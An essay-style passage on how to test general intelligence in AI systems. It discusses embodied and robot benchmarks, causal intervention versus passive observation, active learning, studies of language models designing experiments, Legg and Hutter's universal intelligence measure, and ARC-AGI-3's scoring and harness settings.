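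Tan and Jaiswal argue that no agreed test for artificial general intelligence exists, so the judgment that it has been achieved will depend on a subjective consensus. Superhuman skill at chess did not produce that consensus, and neither did good results on law or mathematics exams. They expect written tests of common sense to convince some people but not enough. They predict that most discerning researchers would be fully convinced only after a robot had dealt successfully with live, uncontrolled situations for a long time. They consider the real world harder than a game because it is unpredictable, never pauses and never repeats itself exactly. Young children cope with it without being rebooted or redesigned, even though they know far less than a language model.

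This is mainly a prediction about what will persuade people. Chen and colleagues are early evidence against it, since written evidence was enough to persuade them, but they are only four researchers, and the critical comments on their article suggest that many others remain unpersuaded. If exams and games have failed to convince people, a robot might fail too, especially if people raise their standards whenever a machine meets them.

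Tan and Jaiswal are more convincing when they say that a written question simplifies the situation, because whoever writes it has already decided which facts matter. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) give examples of situations where a household robot would have to decide this itself, such as coming across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill lying beside spilled coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Almost any current language model could sensibly answer a written question about each. But the question would already mention the baby, whereas in the house the model would have to notice the baby while doing something else.

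The Tong test, named after the Chinese word for "general", would put a system into a virtual world with physical objects and other agents. Peng and colleagues define a task $T$ as a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable final states:

$$T=(\phi_{\text{initial}},\phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi=\{s \mid f_i(s)=t_i,\ i=1,\dots,k\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world, each $f_i$ measures one of $k$ features of it, and $t_i$ is the value the feature must have. For example, a tester could define a clean table as one with no cups on it and four cups in the cupboard. Every arrangement that meets both conditions counts as success, wherever in the cupboard the cups are. The features can also describe what another agent believes, so a task might be to make sure someone knows where the keys are. A computer can produce unlimited new tasks by changing the features and their values,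 which makes it harder to prepare for particular tasks.

Peng and colleagues want the test to cover five things: an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to set oneself tasks, values that agree with human ones, an understanding of causes, and embodiment. They argue that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. The same argument would imply that no number of grains makes a heap. Treating general intelligence as a matter of degree avoids this problem.

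Peng and colleagues include embodiment in the Tong test because they think artificial general intelligence should serve people and take part in their daily life. That is a reason to want useful machines, but it does not show that a machine without a body is unintelligent. Having human values is also separate from being intelligent, since a very capable system could have bad values. A generally intelligent system might therefore fail the Tong test because it is idle, unhelpful or badly behaved. The test would not require a physical robot, since Peng and colleagues accept virtual bodies.

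### Language models in a humanoid body

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes giving language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked through a harness designed for coding agents and received a simple objective for each task.

Artificial Analysis tested each model on ten tasks. For each task, the model first had five practice attempts in a row, each in a new scene. It could keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code. Artificial Analysis then scored it in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, such as another melody or chess puzzle. Every scored attempt started from a fresh copy of those files, so the model could not improve from one scored attempt to the next. Full success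 earned 100 points, and partial progress earned part of that.

| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The results varied by task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, and most models usually played the whole melody on a toy piano. Astra succeeded every time at the piano, at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

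Several of the tasks combine a problem that a written test could also set with a physical action that it could not.

| Task | What a written test could check | What the robot has to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Find Black's checkmate in one move | Put the right piece on the right square and let go |
| Abacus | Add two numbers | Slide the beads until they show the sum |
| Dishwasher | Explain how to load a dish | Grasp the dish, place it in the rack and take the hands away |
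| Watering plants | Say how much water each pot needs | Pour at least 60 ml into every pot and spill no more than 20% |

A written test would probably show that all these models know how to load a dishwasher, but not that they almost never managed to do it. The practice attempts also test whether a model can learn from its own mistakes, although a text-based game could test that without a body.

*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports another robot test, run on RoboColiseum, a platform that tests robot control in simulation. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it failed to carry it. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The robot could evidently make the movement, and a model that can write about cooking has surely read that pots have handles,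 but it didn't use that knowledge without a reminder. A written question about lifting pots might have been enough of a reminder.

Testers on the same platform also ran what the article calls a deprivation experiment, removing one source of information at a time. When the system got no feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. It put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are very few, but the same model did worse with less information, as one would expect if the objection to isolated testing is right.

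Robot tests can also be unfair. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models' success depended heavily on how testers connected them to the robot. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A person would probably also struggle to load a dishwasher by writing code for a robot with 29 joints. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of Astra a real G1 robot with a spatial memory and ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Astra cleaned up a kitchen it had never seen, without any training for that room. This suggests that at least some failures at household tasks come from difficulty controlling the hands rather than deciding what to do.

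In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees who were not robotics experts to make a robot dog perform several tasks. The team without AI help struggled even to connect to the robot, and so did Claude Opus 4.1 when it worked alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the people had completed. Much of this work was programming, so a good result on a robot test can also reflect skills that have little to do with having a body.

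General models have also improved quickly at controlling robots directly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the company's own index of robot-control systems, in which language models held the top two places in November, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Unless these models trained on a lot of robot data, their progress is evidence against the claim about development, because it suggests that much of what a system learns without a body remains useful once it has one.

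AI models are still slow at controlling robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that the GPT-6 version of Astra could specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, but stopped for seconds at a time to think about the next movement. Such pauses don't lower the score in most written exams, but a robot that pauses that long can't catch a falling cup. A system that needs these pauses can therefore reach its goals in fewer environments.

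## What experiments teach that observation cannot

A system can experiment without a body. A program that changes one line of code and reruns the code has intervened, meaning it has changed something itself to see what follows instead of watching it vary. Passive testing rules out interventions, and an empty environment leaves almost nothing to change. How unfair this is depends on what interventions can teach that observation can't, and on whether more observation would make up for the loss.

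### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes seeing from doing. Someone who sees a barometer fall has reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring one. Pearl writes $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of $Y$ when $X$ happens to have the value $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of $Y$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$.

Suppose a panel has a red lamp ($X$) and a green lamp ($Y$), and a learner looks at it once a minute. In world A, the red lamp is on half the time and influences the green one, which is on 80% of the time when the red lamp is on and 20% of the time when it is off. In world B, the green lamp is on half the time and influences the red one in the same way. The learner will see the same combinations equally often in both worlds:

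| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 40% | 10% |
| Red off | 10% | 40% |

The match does not depend on these particular numbers. Any joint probability of two variables can be split up in either direction:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y \mid x)=P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

If the learner switches the red lamp on by hand, the green lamp will be on 80% of the time in world A but only 50% of the time in world B, where it does not depend on the red lamp. If the learner tries this 20 times and the green lamp is on 16 times, that result is about 47 times as likely in world A as in world B. Watching the lamps without touching them, even for a million minutes, would not have changed the odds between the two worlds.

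One kind of intervention may not be enough to identify the cause. A hidden timer could drive both lamps and produce the same table. Switching the red lamp on would then leave the green one at 50%, just as in world B, so the learner would have to switch the green lamp too to tell the two cases apart.

Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. If the red lamp always came on a second before the green one, world B would look unlikely. With three variables, two that are unrelated to each other may both be related to the third in a pattern that only a common effect produces. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions that observation alone can also identify the causal structure of some linear systems whose noise does not follow a bell curve. These cases rely on extra information or assumptions that the two lamps don't provide.

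### How many experiments are enough

With more variables, the learner also has to decide which ones to set. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments identify all the causal relations among $N$ variables. If the experimenter can randomize any number of variables at once, $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments, rounded down, are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. An experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time needs $N-1$ experiments when $N > 2$.

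| Variables | Experiments, one variable at a time | Experiments, any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Between these extremes, an experimenter who could randomize up to eight of the 64 variables at once would need 19 experiments.

Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. To find out whether one variable influences another, the experimenter randomizes the first and leaves the second alone. Each variable can be given a different binary number, and each experiment can randomize the variables that have a 1 in a particular place. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so at least one experiment randomizes one member of the pair but not the other. When $N$ is an exact power of two, one round of observation without randomization resolves the pairs that remain unclear.

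An intervention can also destroy information. Randomizing a variable hides whatever normally influences it, so an experimenter who randomizes both variables in a pair learns nothing about the link between them. Randomizing every variable at once would hide all the links, so the ability to intervene is useful only if the experimenter chooses the right variables to randomize.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how cases enter the sample. A hidden timer behind the lamps would break the first assumption. They also assume that each experiment reveals the true pattern of dependence, which in practice may take thousands of trials. The table therefore counts kinds of experiment, not how much data each one needs.

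### Choosing what to look at

A learner can also benefit from choosing which data it sees, even if it changes nothing in the world. Suppose a learner faces a row of 1,000 closed boxes. Every box before a certain point is empty, and every box from that point on holds a coin. The learner has to find the first coin. Opening a box near the middle rules out about half of the possible positions, whether or not it holds a coin, and the next box can halve the rest. Ten boxes are enough, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

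Now suppose somebody else opens boxes at random, sometimes the same one twice. To be certain, the learner must see both the last empty box and the first full one, which takes about 1,500 openings on average. After ten random boxes, roughly 170 positions would usually still be possible.

The same difference appears when a small error is acceptable. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), to reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on this kind of problem, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. Gains this large mostly occur with fairly simple rules and favourable noise. If just one of the 1,000 boxes held a coin, no choice of box could rule out half the possibilities. A learner that never reopened a box would open about 500 on average, while one that picked boxes at random, with repeats,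 would open about 1,000.

Statisticians have a general measure of how useful an experiment is likely to be, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The expected information gain of an experiment $x$ is the learner's present uncertainty about the unknown $\theta$, minus the uncertainty it expects to have after seeing the outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid x,y)\big]$$

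In the row of boxes, opening the middle one has an expected gain of one bit, the most a yes-or-no result can give. Opening the tenth has an expected gain of only about 0.08 bits, because it is almost certainly empty.

A learner that cannot act needs more time in the boxes example, but a tester can compensate by showing it more boxes, or better ones. In the lamps example, such a learner cannot find the answer at all, however much more of the same data it sees. A passive exam could still include a fair question about the lamps if the tester provided the results of somebody's interventions.

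### When no action helps

In an empty environment, a learner that is free to act can be as badly off as one that can only watch. Suppose two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, give every possible observation $D$ the same probability, whatever actions $A$ the learner takes. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D,A)}{P(H_2 \mid D,A)}=\frac{P(D \mid H_1,A)}{P(D \mid H_2,A)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

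The learner ends with the same odds it started with. If the tester chose between the hypotheses by tossing a fair coin, any learner would be right half the time on average, whether it was a program that always gives the same answer or the most intelligent being possible. We therefore can't judge a learner by whether its answer is right.

Someone in a small sealed room without windows can't tell whether the room is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared, because dropped objects fall the same way in both cases. Albert Einstein couldn't have told either, but he made this limit a starting point for general relativity.

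This is the soundest version of the objection to isolated tests, because it doesn't rely on a comparison with human weakness. But it applies only to questions that no available action can answer. Someone in an empty white room could still tie a shoe to its lace, let it swing, and estimate the strength of gravity from the lace's length and the time each swing takes. A person who failed to do this would have missed an available experiment, which would be some evidence about their ability.

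A robot in an empty room could likewise investigate itself. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does not know which objects around it are parts of its body. It sends control signals in random order and compares how each object changes with and without a signal. It then reshuffles the record many times to check whether chance could explain the difference. In a simulation with a robotic arm, the method at its strictest setting found 97% of what belonged to the arm, but only 65% of what it picked out was part of the arm.

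Before excusing a failure, a tester therefore has to work out which actions the learner could have taken and whether any of them would have distinguished between the hypotheses. The tester can also accept "there is no way to tell" as the right answer. A learner that confidently said which of the two sealed rooms it was in would then show a real fault, even though no learner could have found out.

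### Riding along and watching others

In a famous experiment, Held and Hein tried to separate acting from watching by putting pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one walked while the other rode. The kittens had grown up in the dark, and each pair spent three hours a day in the lit carousel. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a surface that appears to drop away on one side although a kitten can't fall. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the apparent drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

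The riders might have been too frightened or sluggish to respond. To check this, Hein, Held and a colleague later let kittens see through one eye while walking and through the other while riding. The same kitten succeeded with the first eye and failed with the second, so general fear or sluggishness could not explain the failure. In another follow-up, kittens that rode first and walked later learned a simple visual response, but they took longer.

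Other researchers had trouble repeating Held and Hein's result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues proposed that the kittens riding in the carousel had paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars race on a track. These kittens learned to distinguish depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Watching the cars gave the kittens no control over anything they saw, so walking is probably not necessary for learning to see depth. Held and Hein's result is better evidence that kittens learn poorly while riding in a dull carousel than that they need to walk to learn.

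A study of human adults separates experimenting from observing more cleanly. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), people had to find out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether any one of those was enough (an "any" rule) or all of them had to be present (an "all" rule). One group chose its own tests. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. People in a third group proposed tests but received the results of somebody else's tests.

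| "All" rule | Found the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw another person's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

The first two groups had the same evidence, so missing information can't explain the gap between them. People who chose their tests could check whichever idea they were considering. The third group's very low score suggests that planning tests is of little use without seeing the results, though seeing outcomes of tests they had not proposed may also have confused people.

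Psychologists had long thought that adults were bad at "all" rules, and in some studies preschool children did better. Those studies had shown adults a fixed sequence of evidence. Samiei and colleagues conclude that the adults failed largely because they could only watch. This comes close to supporting the objection to isolated tests, since a passive test made people look less capable than they were. The effect was moderate, however, since almost half of those who only watched still found the right objects.

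### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Most of a language model's training is passive, because the model predicts text that people wrote. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Pearl, who argues that a system which only optimizes some property of observed data can't get beyond association. If he is right, letting such a system experiment during a test would come too late.

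Lampinen and colleagues trained a program to imitate an expert without letting it act. In each example, the expert set five variables in turn, watched what happened, and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In training, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test, where the program could act, D was the strongest influence on E. The program ran the experiments, found the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

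In another test, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, was given four worked examples of a puzzle. It could use the same experimental strategy when the answer was a kind of feature that had never been correct in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that observation has limits, and their program still had to intervene during the test. They argue that a record of an experiment shows the effects of an intervention even to a reader who did not perform it. A model trained on scientific papers and accounts of people debugging software has read about many interventions and their results. The causal systems in the study were small and free of loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Even so, a passively trained model may know how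 to experiment, and a test that forbids experiments would not measure that ability.

### How well language models choose experiments

Samiei and colleagues also let six language models, most of them now superseded, choose their own tests in the machine task. The table gives the share of attempts in which people or models found both the right objects and the right rule.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
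|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. The other models could experiment just as freely but mostly did badly on the "all" rule, a weakness that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) also notes in earlier agents. Every model chose its own tests, so these results do not show how much lower the models would have scored if they could only observe.

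Liu and colleagues gave 13 newer models a harder problem, with meaningless variable names so that the models could not rely on memory. Each model had to find the direct causes of an outcome using a limited number of observations and experiments. If X affects Y only through Z, changing X will change Y even though X is not a direct cause. To find this out, the model has to run a controlled experiment, changing X while holding Z fixed.

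Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received results from properly controlled experiments, but in nine when the experiments were uncontrolled. Across all the models, 94.5% of the errors that Liu and colleagues traced came from failing to collect adequate evidence, and very few from misreading good evidence. A passive test that supplied good evidence would therefore have overstated some of these models' ability to find things out for themselves.

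Giving the models 125 times the budget raised their success rate from 17% to 78%, but they still rarely ran controlled experiments. When Liu and colleagues limited how much data a model could buy at once, the share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the success rate rose from 21% to 64%. GPT-6 Astra, however, ran controlled experiments without being told to and solved all 15 cases in one set.

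*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real troubleshooting. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse, has become less productive, and must then recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls. In some cases the records are misleading, and the agent has to move a control in the direction that seems harmful. GPT-6 Astra repaired the system and correctly explained the cause in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%.

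Gemini was among the best models in a companion test where the question specified which comparison to make, which suggests it was much better at answering a causal question than at working out which one to ask. Agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so most failures happened earlier, in the choice of experiments. No model reliably repaired systems with two independent faults.

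Other studies find similar weaknesses. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), language models allowed a limited number of interventions claimed too many causal links and were wrong in a larger share of their claims than a classical statistical method was. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that choosing biology experiments by expected information gain, with the help of specially trained models, yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, though the leading methods tied on one dataset.

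These failures are hard to blame on isolation, because the agents could act and the right experiments were available. Letting a system experiment rules out one explanation for a poor result, but it also tests an ability that many current models only partly have.

### Very little data and a very strong mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story meant to show that people underestimate how much a strong mind could infer from a little observation. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. Scientists spend ten years studying this first grid of data and arrive at two main theories, one of which treats it as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives and fits that theory. The third shows how the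 objects accelerate, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost everything they see.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, and be seriously considering it, by the third frame of a falling apple. He does not say that it would be convinced.

He accepts that there are limits. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repetition adds nothing, and an observer can't learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it. But he thinks people wrongly assume the limit is close to what they could achieve themselves.

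The argument that a small amount of data can be enough is strong. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,000 positions, and 4,194,304 well-used bits could in principle pick out one of $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ possibilities. A tester who gives a system a page of text has not deprived it of information in this sense. If the system fails, it may well be because it made too little use of the page.

Even a large amount of data does not help if it is irrelevant to the question. At least three webcam frames of a falling apple are needed to show acceleration, since three positions give two speeds and one change of speed. Near the ground, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories for the apple differ by only about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect, so the frames would leave the odds between the two theories almost unchanged. The frames also could not show whether the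 apple was falling or the room was accelerating upwards.

Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a mind can prefer one theory over another before the evidence separates them. He appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weights every hypothesis a computer could express by its simplicity. If the world's laws tend to be simple, a mind using this method would guess right more often than chance, even between theories that its data can't separate. But that advantage comes from its starting assumptions, and the method needs infinite computing power. It would also fail whenever the tester had chosen between two equally simple worlds, such as the two with the lamps.

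The scientists in the story are not completely isolated either. Their civilization had already done physics and invented geometry for many dimensions, and a series of pictures shows them the order of events. After millennia they see the aliens push objects around, which lets them watch somebody else's interventions. They learn most of the aliens' physics later, from papers about the aliens' experiments, once they can reply and have talked their way onto the aliens' internet.

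## Tests that require exploration

Testing whether a system can learn by acting requires an environment where its actions affect what happens. A 2007 mathematical definition of intelligence shows why.

### A sum over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from an informal definition of intelligence close to the one used here. To turn that definition into a number, they have an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible.

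Tests that require exploration use rewards instead of instructions because a system may not understand language, just as people train a dog with treats. However, a system that could do the task well may still score badly if it never works out what the task is.

The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far.
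- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
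- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score over all environments.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about 1/1,000,000. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones, but an agent that handles only simple environments will miss the reward available in the others.

Suppose there are only two environments. The first is a white room that gives a reward of 0.05 on each of ten turns, whatever the agent does. The second has two buttons, and a coin toss at the start determines which one will give a reward of 0.1 per press for ten presses. One agent, the learner, switches buttons if its first press gets no reward. The other, the repeater, always presses the left button. The weights below are invented.

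| | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Repeater's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White room | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two buttons | 1/8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Weighted total | | 0.244 | 0.188 |

The difference between the agents' scores comes entirely from the buttons. The white room adds 0.125 to every possible agent's score, so a test that used only the white room would rank them all equal.

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. However, an ability that nobody can observe in a white room may be easy to observe elsewhere.

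A short test can also penalise exploration that would have raised an agent's score later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to score 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then scores 1.0 per turn. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000 turns.

### Environments that respond to the agent

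Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because $E$ is infinite and no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Environments like the white room add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't affect comparisons in the full sum, but in a finite test they take up time that the tester could have spent telling agents apart.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that accepts an environment only if, whatever the agent has done so far, at least two sequences of next actions, within a fixed length, lead to different total rewards. The white room fails this condition from the start. A game in which one wrong move locks the player in a cell with no rewards also fails, because nothing the player does after that move changes the total. The game would be acceptable if the player could get out of the cell.

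They also balance the rewards, so that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. If each press of the wrong button in the example gave a reward of −0.1 instead of 0, the repeater's expected reward would fall to zero, and the learner's would be 0.9. An agent must then use what it observes to do better than chance.

The test is "anytime", meaning the tester can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, though a longer test would give a better one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) write in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that it starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to how well the subject does. The result reflects how far the subject gets.

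In a simplified prototype of the test, people and some standard learning programs did the same exercises, with an interface suited to each, and people did not clearly beat the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, possibly because its patterns were too simple, its range of environments was too narrow and it did not adapt to the subject. Ranking agents requires an environment that responds to them, but such an environment may still reward a very limited skill.

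### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known exploration test for language models is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, released in March 2026. The two earlier versions were passive tests in which the system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public, whose rules the system has to discover by playing (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

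On each turn the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something moves. It can then press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, although each game allows only some of these actions. Nothing changes while the system is thinking.

The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It explains how to reply, but not what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, digits or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They rely on ideas that the designers expect any person to have, for example that objects persist and can collide, and that some things pursue goals.

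An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Apart from the first levels, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If people needed $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the system needed $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

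A system that matches the human action count gets 100% for the level. One that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a system that matched people on the first two, took twice as many actions on the third and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 0.75)/15, or 25%.

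Squaring the ratio penalises blind search. A small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture won a 2025 preview competition. It completed 18 levels but scored only 12.58%. The rule also penalises careful exploration. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that every extra exploratory action lowers the score, while computation inside the system does not.

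The score also doesn't include cost. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

### What "humans can solve every game" means

At launch, humans could solve all the games, and the best language models scored under 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, which counted as solvable if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The designers revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard.

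The human action count for each level is also roughly the median among only the people who finished that level, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model with that score would seem to have about half of human ability, even though it had done as well as the average tester.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
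|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores above 97% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the test can no longer separate the strongest models when they have a suitable setup.

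According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human count on 96% of levels. It used its own compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

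### What differed between the setups

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools. They differ mainly in what the model can remember.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI investigated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also removed the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

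OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. Its "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory features, including preserved reasoning. By default, neither gives the model a tool for running code.

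The adapted setup is the better guide to capability. Forgetting one's reasoning after every move is not part of learning an unfamiliar game, and the human testers did not have to play that way. A postal chess player who remembered nothing between moves except their written notes would probably play below their ability.

The difference between models also suggests that the adapter removes an obstacle rather than supplying the answers. Restoring memory recovered almost all of the points that GPT-6 Astra had been missing, but less than a third of those that GPT-5.6 Sol had been missing. If the adapter had supplied the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol should also have scored close to 100%. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, and the foundation has sometimes described the public set as easier than the unpublished one and sometimes as harder.

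The test conditions were therefore to blame for one model's low scores but mostly not for the other's, and nobody could have known this from the scores alone.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, pointing out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. This shows how much the standard harness's restriction mattered, but the adapter contained no knowledge of the games, so the model still had to work them out. TNW is right that comparing the newer model's 99.9% with the older one's 7.8% is misleading, since the improvement in the standard harness was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

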